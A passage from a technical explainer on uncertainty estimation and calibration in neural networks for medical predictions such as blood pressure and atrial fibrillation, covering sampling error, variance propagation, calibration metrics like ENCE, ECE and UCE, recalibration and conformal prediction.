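A correct formula doesn't guarantee a correct total. In those figures, the two parts add up to about 3.3 with all the images, but the squared error was about 15. The comparison is rough because Kendall and Gal trained on absolute rather than squared errors, so their noise figure may not be a true variance. Still, a gap that large suggests the total was too small.

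A network with no noise output needs another estimate of the noise. The simplest is a constant variance for all patients, tuned on data. Without a noise estimate, the standard deviation in the blood pressure example would be 2.8 instead of 10.4. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues, 2026) found that blood pressure models of this kind needed recalibration before their uncertainty was useful.

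### How many passes are enough?

The between-pass variance is an estimate from a sample, so it changes if the computer repeats the whole procedure. For outputs that are close to Gaussian, (K − 1) times the sample variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean K − 1 and variance 2(K − 1). The standard error of the variance, as a fraction of the true value, is therefore

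√(2/(K − 1))

| Passes | Standard error of the between-pass variance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 801 | 5% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many passes. The error is larger if the outputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian because a few draws of the weights give very different predictions.

How much this error matters depends on how doctors use the variance. In the blood pressure example, an error of 71% in a between-pass variance of 7.6 changes the total standard deviation by only about 0.3 mmHg, because the noise variance is much larger. The error matters much more if doctors use the between-pass variance alone to flag patients as unfamiliar. Suppose one patient's true between-pass variance is 20% higher than another's. With 10 passes each, the estimates will put the two patients in the wrong order about 40% of the time, and with 50 passes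 about a quarter of the time.

More passes only give a more precise estimate of the variance of the approximate posterior. They can't correct a posterior that is too narrow or a dropout rate that doesn't suit the data.

Computing time usually limits the number of passes. Bench and colleagues used 50 passes for blood pressure and 100 for atrial fibrillation, the most that ran in a reasonable time. Kendall and Gal's model took 150 milliseconds per pass on one image, so 50 passes in sequence would take about 7.5 seconds. Limited memory made it difficult to run the passes in parallel. Repeated passes need much less computation if only the last few layers contain dropout, because the computer can run the earlier layers once and reuse the result. The noise output adds almost no computation.

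### Replacing the passes with a calculation

Variance propagation avoids sampling by calculating how uncertainty in the weights spreads through the network. Each layer receives a mean and a variance for every value instead of a single number, and passes on a new mean and variance. The idea goes back at least to Frey and Hinton (1999), but it has been hard to apply to modern networks, which have many layers of different types. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) developed a version for these networks, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*.

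For a weight with mean m and variance v, multiplied by an independent input with mean a and variance b, the rules are

mean = ma

variance = (v + m²)b + va²

If the weight has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, and the input has mean 2 and variance 0.25, the product has mean 1 and variance 0.105. The layer adds up the means and variances of all the products that feed into a unit.

The mean and variance are harder to compute for the output of a nonlinear function. A common shortcut treats the function as a straight line near the input's mean, which ignores the effect of the input's variance on the output's mean. For example, a ReLU unit turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the shortcut gives an output mean of 0, while the correct value is about 0.40. CVP uses formulas for the output's mean and variance that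 are exact when the input is Gaussian.

Modern networks also contain normalization layers, which divide a set of values by their standard deviation. Sampled weights make that standard deviation vary too. CVP replaces the variance used to compute it with its expected value, so the layer divides by a fixed number and the simple rules apply again.

All of these rules wrongly treat the values inside a layer as independent, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore multiply the variance at key layers by correction factors fitted to held-out data.

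They tested CVP on networks trained with IVON. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The last column gives the largest share of images the network could classify with an error rate of at most 1%, starting with those it was most confident about.

| Method | Time relative to one sampled pass | Accuracy | ECE | Share answered at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
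| One pass with the mean weights | 0.9 | 87.2% | 0.046 | 52.8% |
| Two sampled passes | 2.0 | 87.0% | 0.027 | 54.2% |
| Four sampled passes | 4.0 | 87.5% | 0.020 | 56.0% |
| CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 0.019 | 56.9% |

CVP was better than four sampled passes here and took less time, but its calibration was not always better. For one network that answered questions about photographs, the ECE was 0.037 with CVP and 0.021 with four sampled passes.

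Replacing 50 or 100 passes with CVP in a medical device would be premature. The detailed comparisons use only two or four sampled passes, and at four passes the standard error of a variance estimate is about 80% of the true variance. The tests included no medical data and no numerical predictions such as blood pressure. CVP also roughly doubles the memory needed and requires some held-out data. But if it still performs well when compared with many more passes, it would remove both the sampling error and most of the delay.

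### Do the two parts measure different things?

The formulas always produce two numbers, but they may not separately measure a lack of training data and noise. If they did, a doctor could use them to decide whether to repeat the measurement or refer the patient.

Results on small problems give some support for separating epistemic uncertainty from the total. Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 points from a curve with noise that varied along its length. The epistemic part was high where points were scarce, as it should be, while the total did not show where they were scarce. Using the epistemic part to choose new training points improved the model more than using the total in two of three test problems, and about equally in the third. But this split came from a method whose results resembled those of thorough Markov chain sampling. Standard variational inference, which many medical applications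 rely on, split the uncertainty differently.

Larger tests are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) applied the entropy formulas to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and a Laplace approximation. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the methods. At 0.99, the two parts put the images in nearly the same order, so the second adds almost no information about which images are more uncertain.

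Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training data and a network should therefore have more of both kinds about them. To estimate this effect, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among human labellers and found a correlation of at most 0.45. Human disagreement is a noisy measure, which lowers the correlation, so the unavoidable part may be somewhat larger, but it is unlikely to explain correlations close to 1.

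High correlations also appear with data other than photographs. Bench and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 in their blood pressure models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for a network trained with Bayes by Backprop.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A classifier calculates a score and converts it into a probability p, and a small change in the score changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. Suppose that drawing new weights gives the score the same variance v for every patient. The between-pass variance is then roughly p²(1 − p)²v, and the aleatoric part is roughly p(1 − p). Both are largest when p is 50% and fall as p approaches 0% or 100%, so they rank patients identically even though the uncertainty about the score is the same for everyone.

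In regression, the coupling can come from training, because the loss fits σ² to the squared error, whatever caused that error. If a network predicts poorly for a group of patients because it has seen too few of them, it may learn a high noise variance for that group. Each training error also includes the variation between passes, because it comes from a pass with sampled weights. If the real noise variance is 92.4 and the between-pass variance is 7.6, the noise output will tend towards 100, and adding 7.6 again counts the between-pass variance twice. Kendall and Gal found that when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty, it ranked the pixels of an image much as the other kind did, and they suggested that each partly compensates for the absence of the other.

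*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, leaving total uncertainty almost entirely aleatoric.

Newer designs try to learn the epistemic and aleatoric parts separately. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one set of parameters to predict reducible errors and another to predict persistent disagreement about labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, and the aleatoric estimates followed the disagreement between annotators. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) also reports an epistemic estimate that follows errors and an aleatoric one that follows ambiguity. These results are promising, but training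 on disagreement requires data that record it, such as several experts' labels for the same scan.

A low correlation isn't enough, since two columns of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. Mucsányi and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a measure of how far an image lies from the training data. The distance measure was the best in their test at detecting corrupted images, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same type and strength, and its advantage disappeared with stronger ones. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, using 13 partly artificial data sets whose true posterior is known. They also point out that researchers don't all agree on how to define the two parts, so a method can do well under one definition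 and badly under another.

For now, a doctor should not rely on the split alone to choose between a repeat measurement and a referral. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which studies PPG signals, recommends similar caution about using the split for diagnosis or for deciding what data to collect. The total variance is less vulnerable, because shifting variance from one part to the other does not change the sum.

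## How can one tell whether the variance is calibrated?

Researchers test the variance by running the network on patients who were not used to train it and whose true values are known, then comparing the predicted variances with the actual errors. They can check ranking, scale or coverage, and a variance can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Ranking is correct if predictions with a larger variance tend to have larger errors. Scale is correct if the variance matches the mean squared error, so predictions with a variance of 100 mmHg² should have a mean squared error of 100 mmHg². Coverage is correct if 95% intervals contain 95% of the true values.

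### Four networks with the same errors

Suppose a watch estimates blood pressure for equal numbers of people who are sitting and people who are walking. The errors are Gaussian and average zero in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg for sitters and 13.2 mmHg for walkers. The mean squared error across both groups is about 100. The table compares four made-up networks with exactly these errors but different predicted standard deviations. Coverage is the percentage of true values within two predicted standard deviations of the prediction, which should be 95.4%.

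| Stated standard deviation, sitting / walking | Ranking | Mean stated variance | Coverage, sitting | Coverage, walking | Coverage, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 13.2 (correct) | right | 100 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| 10 / 10 (constant) | none | 100 | over 99.9% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| 2.5 / 6.6 (halved) | right | 25 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 13.2 / 5 (swapped) | wrong | 100 | over 99.9% | 55.1% | 77.6% |

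The constant network looks good overall, with the right mean variance and 93.5% coverage. But it doesn't help a doctor decide which estimates to trust, and its intervals miss the true pressure for 13% of walkers and almost no sitters. The halved network ranks patients perfectly, but its intervals are far too narrow.

The swapped network is most confident where it is least accurate, but its mean variance still matches the mean squared error because the variance is too low where errors are large and too high where they are small, and the two mistakes cancel. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, gives this kind of cancellation as the reason not to rely on a comparison of overall means.

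### Measuring the ranking

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the patients by variance with their order by size of error:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of patients and d is the difference between a patient's two ranks. If patients tie, one calculates the ordinary correlation between the ranks instead. A value of 1 means the two rankings put the patients in the same order, and 0 means the rankings have no relationship.

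Even with perfect variances, the rank correlation ρ is well below 1, because a patient with a wide spread of possible errors can still have a small error by luck. For the correct network in the table, ρ is about 0.47. If the true spread were nearly the same for all patients, ρ would be close to zero however good the variances were. A ρ of 0.3 therefore means little by itself. Rank correlation is more useful for comparing methods on the same patients.

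Another way to test ranking is to plot the error against the share of cases kept. The researcher sorts the cases by variance, gradually removes the most uncertain ones, and calculates the error of the rest. For the correct network, the root mean squared error is 10 with all cases kept, 8.6 with three quarters kept, and 5 with half kept. The error stays near 10 for the constant network and rises to 13.2 for the swapped network.

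The halved network has the same curve as the correct one, so this plot does not test scale. A clinic that refers every case above a fixed variance needs the scale to be right. In *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) saw this with networks that classified photographs. Before they corrected the uncertainties, lowering the rejection threshold had little effect at first because few predictions had a high estimated uncertainty. Bench and colleagues discuss a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs, electrical recordings of the heart) in which removing uncertain cases improved accuracy. They note that this indicates some calibration but does not show whether the uncertainty is accurate enough for clinical use.

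### ENCE and its critics

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, defined calibration as a condition on scale. Among all predictions with the same stated variance σ², the mean squared error should equal σ². Since hardly any two predictions have exactly the same variance, they sort the cases by variance, divide them into B bins of equal size, and calculate the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE):

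ENCE = (1/B) Σ |RMV_b − RMSE_b| / RMV_b

RMV_b is the square root of the mean stated variance in bin b, and RMSE_b is the root mean squared error there. The halved network has an ENCE of 1 because its errors are twice as large as stated. The swapped network has an ENCE of 1.13.

The constant network, however, has an ENCE of about zero. All its stated variances are equal, so each bin holds a random mixture of sitters and walkers with a typical error of 10. Levi and colleagues noted this weakness themselves and suggested also reporting the coefficient of variation of the stated standard deviations (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is zero for the constant network.

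*Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (2021) combines ENCE and the coefficient of variation, c, into one score, log(ENCE + 1/c). This obscures the calibration error. If c is 0.4, then 1/c is 2.5, and a tenfold increase in ENCE from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the sum only from 2.55 to 3. A large c also isn't good in itself, since random standard deviations vary a lot too. Reporting ENCE and c separately seems better.

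Pernot's main objection is that ENCE depends on the number of bins. Even with perfect calibration, the error in a bin of k cases differs from its expected value by chance, with a relative standard error of about 1/√(2k). The average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that, so a calibrated network has

ENCE ≈ 0.56/√k

This gives 5% for 5,000 cases in 36 bins, which matches what Pernot found by simulation, and 13% for 200 cases in 10 bins. For a fixed test set, the figure grows with the square root of the number of bins, so researchers can make a well-calibrated network look better by using fewer bins.

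The objection matters less for a badly calibrated network, because the real gap is much larger than the chance differences. For networks close to calibration, Pernot suggests calculating ENCE with several numbers of bins, plotting it against the square root of the number of bins, and extending the line back to zero. On a set of about 13,900 predicted molecular energies, this method gave about 2%, compared with an earlier ENCE estimate of about 5%.

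Outliers also make calibration hard to judge. Suppose 90% of errors are 3.3 mmHg and 10% are 30 mmHg. The root mean squared error is 10, so a stated standard deviation of 10 has the right scale, but intervals of two standard deviations contain only 90% of the true values. In a small test set, the estimated scale also depends heavily on how many of the large errors happen to be included. *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions* (2024) concludes that heavy tails make several calibration statistics unreliable, and considers prediction intervals the most promising alternative to standard deviations.

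To test average calibration, the same work recommends the mean squared z-score, which should equal 1, where z is the error divided by the stated standard deviation. Because this score compares each error with its own standard deviation, it detects the problem with the swapped network, which scores 3.6, but it still does not detect the problem with the constant network.

### Coverage, and scores that reward honesty

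Coverage is the share of true values y that lie between the lower limit l and the upper limit u of their intervals:

coverage = (1/n) Σ 1[l ≤ y ≤ u]

The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The measure is easy to understand, requires no assumption about the shape of the errors, and is hardly affected by how extreme an outlier is. But as the constant network shows, the right overall coverage doesn't mean the intervals are right for each kind of patient.

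Checking coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, does not show whether the predicted widths are informative about individual cases. Levi and colleagues constructed an example in which the true values follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and each predicted distribution is a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails. Its width is the absolute value of an independent draw from the same Gaussian, so it is unrelated to the case. The ratio of two independent draws from this Gaussian follows a Cauchy distribution, so the coverage is exactly right at every level even though the widths are random.

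Proper scoring rules are harder to satisfy, because a network gets the best expected score only by stating the true distribution. The Winkler interval score applies to an interval that should contain a share 1 − α of the true values:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside)

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each mmHg by which the true pressure falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 mmHg of width. An interval from 110 to 150 mmHg scores 40 if it contains the true pressure, and 240 if the true pressure is 155 mmHg.

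The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) evaluates the whole predicted distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the predicted probability that the value is at most z. The ideal F would jump from 0 to 1 at the true value, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the predicted F is from that step. If a network predicts a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the absolute error.

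The negative log-likelihood is also a proper scoring rule. For a Gaussian prediction, it equals the training loss from the previous section plus ½ log 2π. The next table gives the expected scores of the four networks, with ENCE calculated for a very large test set. Lower scores are better.

| Network | ENCE | Interval score, 95% | CRPS | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 42.5 | 5.13 | 3.51 |
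| Constant | 0 | 55.2 | 5.42 | 3.72 |
| Halved | 1.00 | 80.8 | 5.55 | 4.32 |
| Swapped | 1.13 | 105.8 | 6.13 | 4.79 |

Unlike ENCE, all three scores rank the correct network above the constant one. But CRPS changes little, and halving every standard deviation makes it only 8% worse.

These scores also reward accuracy, so they can favour an overconfident network over a calibrated one. If a network's errors have a standard deviation of 6 but it predicts 4, its expected CRPS is 3.5. A calibrated network whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 has a worse expected CRPS, 5.6. A doctor might well prefer the more accurate network, but its better score doesn't mean that its intervals are right.

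In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025), Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues compared calibration measures on 16 real and 10 artificial data sets. They also applied four correction methods to the networks for the real data. For nearly every combination of data set and method, calibration improved according to at least one measure and worsened according to another. Researchers could therefore make almost any correction look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

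Wibbeke and colleagues tested calibration measures by simulating perfectly calibrated predictions and then distorting them. They recommend ENCE, which was among the most reliable at detecting the distortions. Most of the scoring rules did not detect the change when every standard deviation was multiplied by 0.9, but the study counted only changes of at least 3%. For Gaussian errors, that distortion raises the expected CRPS by about 0.3%, while ENCE goes from nearly zero to 0.11. ENCE did poorly on the noise-free artificial data, where it ranked the networks in roughly the opposite order to most other measures.

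### ECE and UCE for diagnoses

For a diagnosis, the stated probability takes the place of the interval. To calculate ECE, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted class) and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 200 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, and another 800 have an average confidence of 99% and are right 97% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.036.

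Chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise ECE, just as chance differences raise ENCE. A calibrated network whose predictions all have 90% confidence would show an average gap of about 0.024 in bins of 100 cases. Harris and colleagues also note that bins of equal width leave most cases in the few bins near 100%, and that ECE ignores the probabilities of all classes but the most likely one. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses bins with equal numbers of cases and averages over all classes, while smoothed ECE replaces the bins with a continuous curve. In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, these changes made little difference to the ranking of methods for detecting atrial fibrillation.

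Uncertainty calibration error (UCE), which Laves and colleagues proposed, replaces confidence with entropy, and accuracy with the error rate:

UCE = Σ (n_b/n) |error rate_b − entropy_b|

Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives it a range of 0 to 1. For two classes, *A systematic evaluation* also halves the result, because a completely unsure network has a normalized entropy of 1 but is wrong only half the time.

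Halving the entropy makes it match a calibrated network's error rate at 50% and 100% confidence, but not in between. If a network gives one of two diagnoses a probability of 90% and is right exactly 90% of the time, its entropy is 0.469 bits, half of which is 0.23, while its error rate is 0.10. UCE is therefore 0.13, even though the network is perfectly calibrated. This false error peaks at 0.16, when confidence is 80%.

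UCE can also give an overconfident network a good score. If the network's confidence is 97% and it is right 90% of the time, half the entropy is 0.097 and the error rate is 0.10, so UCE is almost zero. This would help explain why UCE ranked the methods for atrial fibrillation so differently from ECE.

Laves and colleagues published the reviews of their rejected conference submission, along with their reply. One reviewer objected that ECE and UCE are both biased by an amount that depends on the network, so neither can fairly compare networks. Laves and colleagues replied that UCE at least detects a useless network. If half the patients have a disease and the network gives everyone 50%, ECE is zero but UCE is 50%. But a 50% prediction that is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, so this is an argument for measuring how informative a network is. The halved version of UCE would also be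 zero in this example, because both sides of the comparison are 0.5.

The mismatch remains with more classes. In *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*, Thompson and Desai (2026) generated random probabilities for 3 or 10 classes and drew each true class from them, which guarantees calibration. As they increased the number of cases from 10,000 to 10 million, ECE fell towards zero but UCE levelled off above zero.

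The proposed replacement, variation calibration error (VCE), compares the entropy of the stated probabilities with the entropy of the observed shares of right and wrong predictions. If a network states 90% and is right 90% of the time, the two entropies are equal and the VCE is zero. But swapping the shares of right and wrong predictions leaves the entropy unchanged, so a network that stated 90% and was right only 10% of the time would also get a VCE of zero. It therefore makes sense to report ECE alongside VCE.

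For numerical predictions, UCE instead compares the mean variance in each bin with the mean squared error, which avoids the mismatch. But Wibbeke and colleagues warn that UCE is sensitive to outliers and may give bins with large variances too much influence, because it doesn't divide by the variance as ENCE does.

### From the whole test set to one patient

Harris and colleagues distinguish types of reliability by how many cases a test averages over. Global reliability is averaged over the whole test set, as in overall coverage. Local reliability is averaged over cases with similar stated uncertainty, as in ENCE and ECE. A subgroup test groups cases by other properties, such as age or signal quality. Individual reliability would mean that the uncertainty is right for a single patient's prediction, which is what a doctor with one reading needs.

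The constant network passes the global and local tests and fails only when the researcher tests sitters and walkers separately. As *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) states, this requires information beyond the predictions, errors and variances. Pernot's *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) notes that none of the usual plots tests reliability across the range of inputs.

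The subgroups should be ones that a doctor could identify before knowing the true diagnosis. *A systematic evaluation* instead divides the atrial fibrillation results by true diagnosis, which can make even a perfectly calibrated network look miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of patients have the condition and the network gives everyone a 70% chance of it. Among those who have it, the network is always right but only 70% confident, a gap of 30 points between accuracy and confidence. Among the rest, it is always wrong but still 70% confident, a gap of 70 points. These gaps are useful for showing which patients the network gets wrong, but they don't measure calibration. Dividing the cases by predicted diagnosis avoids the problem.

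One cannot tell whether an individual prediction is reliable, because it has only one outcome. If a network gives a patient a 25% chance of exceeding 140 mmHg, a cuff reading of 145 is compatible with 25%, but also with 10% or 90%. The size of the error isn't much more informative. From a single Gaussian error of 8 mmHg, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 255 mmHg.

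Repeated readings from the same patient help only partly. If the network makes the same mistake on every reading, the readings reveal the mistake but not how often it happens among similar patients. Patients can also be similar in many ways. Ten yes/no characteristics define 1,024 subgroups, so having 100 patients in each would take more than 100,000 patients. In practice, researchers have to choose a few medically important subgroups and assume that the result for a subgroup holds for its members.

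### Thousands of recordings, few patients

Wibbeke and colleagues found that the measures became reasonably stable with at least 500 to 1,000 test cases. They also suggest about 100 cases per bin, which they call an educated guess. These figures assume independent cases. But PPG test sets usually contain many short recordings from each person, and a network that misjudges one person's pulse shape will probably do so in all of that person's recordings.

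Survey statisticians have a standard formula for how many independent cases such data are worth. With n recordings, m from each patient, and a correlation r between results from the same patient, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

One of the blood pressure test sets in *A systematic evaluation* has 57,600 recordings from 144 patients, or 400 per patient. If the correlation r between recordings from the same patient were 0.2, which is only an assumption, the set would give about as much information as 710 independent cases. The standard error of a coverage of 95% would then be 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.09 if all the recordings were independent. Dividing the 710 cases equally into 15 bins would leave fewer than 50 in each.

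The atrial fibrillation test set has 15,377 recordings from 24 people. Only five of them do not have the condition, and 9,580 of the recordings come from those five. Researchers can get a realistic margin of error by resampling people instead of single recordings and recalculating the calibration measure each time, but with only five people without the condition, even that margin would be very rough.

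## Can a badly scaled variance be corrected?

If a network's variances rank patients correctly but are all too small, multiplying them by one number can correct them. This method, variance scaling, needs a calibration set: labelled cases that are in neither the training set nor the final test set. For each case, one divides the squared error by the predicted variance, then averages the ratios:

s² = (1/n) Σ (error² / predicted variance)

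A badly scaled variance can be corrected by multiplying every predicted standard deviation by a constant, s. The square of s is the average, across patients, of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. For example, if three patients have errors of 6, −9 and 12 mmHg and predicted standard deviations of 3, 3 and 4 mmHg, the ratios are 4, 9 and 9. Their average is 7.33, so s is 2.7, and the corrected standard deviations are 8.1, 8.1 and 10.8 mmHg.

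This choice of s makes the mean squared z-score on the calibration set equal 1. It also minimizes the negative log-likelihood for Gaussian predictions, which is how Levi and colleagues derived the method in 2019. They applied it to networks that draw boxes around objects in photographs, and found that one factor worked about as well as much more complicated corrections.

The scaling factor s is hard to overfit because it is a single number. With 100 independent cases and Gaussian errors, its standard error is about 7%. But outliers affect s strongly because s² is an average of squares. If 99 cases are well calibrated and one has an error ten times its predicted standard deviation, s is about 1.4, and every patient's interval becomes 41% wider.

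Scaling the variance changes neither the predictions nor the order of the patients by variance, so it can't help a network that is most confident about the wrong patients. It also multiplies the between-pass variance and the noise variance by the same factor, even if only one of them was too small.

### Why the variances come out too small

Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2020) brought the method to medical imaging in *Well-Calibrated Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning*, where they argued that networks systematically underestimate their uncertainty. The noise output learns to match the squared error on the training data. A large network partly memorises those data, so its errors are larger on new patients. If the typical error is 6 in training and 9 on new patients, the network will still predict an error of about 6, so s should be about 1.5.

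Laves and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout on four tasks: estimating the proportion of tumour cells in breast tissue, estimating bone age from images of the hand, tracking surgical instruments, and finding the position and angle of a needle in three-dimensional optical scans. For the breast tissue, scaling reduced the uncertainty calibration error (UCE) from 0.47 to 0.23, while a more flexible correction reduced it only to 0.34. For the instruments, UCE was already low, and either correction reduced it only from 0.08 to 0.07.

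They also rejected cases above a variance threshold. As they lowered the threshold, the error of the remaining cases fell steadily, which did not happen with an ensemble of five networks. Scaling can't have improved the ranking, though, because it changes how many cases a given threshold rejects but keeps them in the same order.

Later work has been less clear-cut. Laves and colleagues reported that scaling recalibrated the uncertainty in all their experiments, but they measured this with UCE, and Wibbeke and colleagues later found that nearly every correction does well on some measures and badly on others. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* likewise found no single best method for PPG signals. The explanation for the underestimate still seems sound, and the correction takes so little work that there is little reason not to try it.

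### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

For a diagnosis, the equivalent of variance scaling is temperature scaling. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it has a score v for each class. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number T:

q_k = exp(v_k/T) / Σ_j exp(v_j/T)

Here q_k is the corrected probability of class k. One chooses the T that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. This temperature acts on the outputs, unlike the one in cold posteriors, which acts on the weight distribution. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, a 95% probability of atrial fibrillation becomes 81%.

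Temperature scaling doesn't change the most probable class, so accuracy stays the same. The order of the patients by confidence also stays the same with two classes, but it can change with three or more. For example, one patient might have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another 55%, 45% and practically zero. After scaling with T = 2, the first patient's top probability is 46% and the second's is 53%.

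For regression, Harris and colleagues treat variance scaling as a form of temperature scaling, with T in place of s². They point out that a single number may not be enough to correct more complex miscalibration, such as overconfidence about some cases and underconfidence about others.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed in the calibration set, but never gives a higher prediction a lower corrected value. Suppose equal numbers of patients have predicted risks of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the disease turns out to be present in 20%, 45%, 40% and 75% of them, respectively. The middle two frequencies are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a risk of 42.5%. The corrected risks are better calibrated, but a doctor can no longer use them to tell the two groups apart.

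The same procedure works for regression if one replaces each predicted variance with the mean squared error of cases with similar variances. Histogram binning is a simpler method that sorts the cases into fixed bins and uses each bin's mean squared error, without requiring these values to increase with the predicted variance.

The table shows the effect of these corrections on the four made-up networks from the previous section, given a very large calibration set. All four networks have errors of 5 mmHg for sitters and 13.2 mmHg for walkers. Each entry gives the standard deviations for sitting / walking.

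| Network | Before | Variance scaling | Isotonic regression | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 / 13.2 | 5 / 13.2 | 5 / 13.2 | 5 / 13.2 |
| Constant | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Halved | 2.5 / 6.6 | 5 / 13.2 | 5 / 13.2 | 5 / 13.2 |
| Swapped | 13.2 / 5 | 24.9 / 9.4 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 13.2 |

All three methods correct the halved network, but none can help the constant network, because its variances contain no information about who is walking. For the swapped network, variance scaling makes the intervals for sitters far too wide, while isotonic regression gives everyone the same variance, which at least matches the average error. Histogram binning corrects even the swapped network, but only because its ranking is consistently reversed. If the variances were random, no function of them could recover the right ones.

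Isotonic regression and binning cannot give a variance larger than the largest value they learned from the calibration set. If an unusual patient's predicted variance is far above any in that set, the correction lowers it to that value, which weakens the signal that the patient is different. Levi and colleagues give the lack of such a limit as one reason to prefer scaling.

Levi and colleagues also criticise an earlier form of isotonic regression, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018. It adjusts the predicted percentiles instead of the variances, so that 10% of true values fall below the 10th percentile, and so on. The share of true values below a percentile never falls as the percentile rises, so a non-decreasing function always fits it perfectly on the calibration set. When Levi and colleagues gave the cases random standard deviations, the predictions still looked calibrated after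 this adjustment.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the interval directly, without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the posterior is any good. In the version that suits a Bayesian network, each case in the calibration set gets a score:

score = |true value − prediction| / predicted standard deviation

For intervals that should contain a share 1 − α of the true values, one sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, that is the 95th smallest. A new patient's interval is the prediction plus or minus this score times the predicted standard deviation. If the score is 2.6 and the network predicts 138 mmHg with a standard deviation of 5, the interval runs from 125 to 151. With a standard deviation of 10, it runs from 112 to 164.

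The method works because of a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient is like the other 99, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being in the first 95 places, and the interval then contains the true value. Harris and colleagues give the general guarantee, where C(x) is the interval for a patient with data x and true value y:

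1 − α ≤ P(y is in C(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 99 cases, the coverage is between 95% and 96%. A 95% interval requires at least 19 cases, because with 18 the rule would use the 19th smallest score, which does not exist.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change the probability of the data. Patients drawn at random from the same clinic are exchangeable, but a patient from another hospital may not be exchangeable with them. Exchangeability also fails when the calibration set contains hundreds of recordings from each of a few people and the new case comes from someone else. Using one recording per person solves the second problem but leaves far fewer cases.

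The 95% is an average over both patients and calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage a clinic gets varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The bigger problem is that coverage can be much lower for some kinds of patient than for others. If we apply the method to the constant network, the 95% intervals extend 21.7 mmHg either side of the prediction. They contain practically all the sitters' true pressures but only 90% of the walkers', so the guarantee holds even though walkers' pressures fall outside the intervals twice as often as the nominal 5%.

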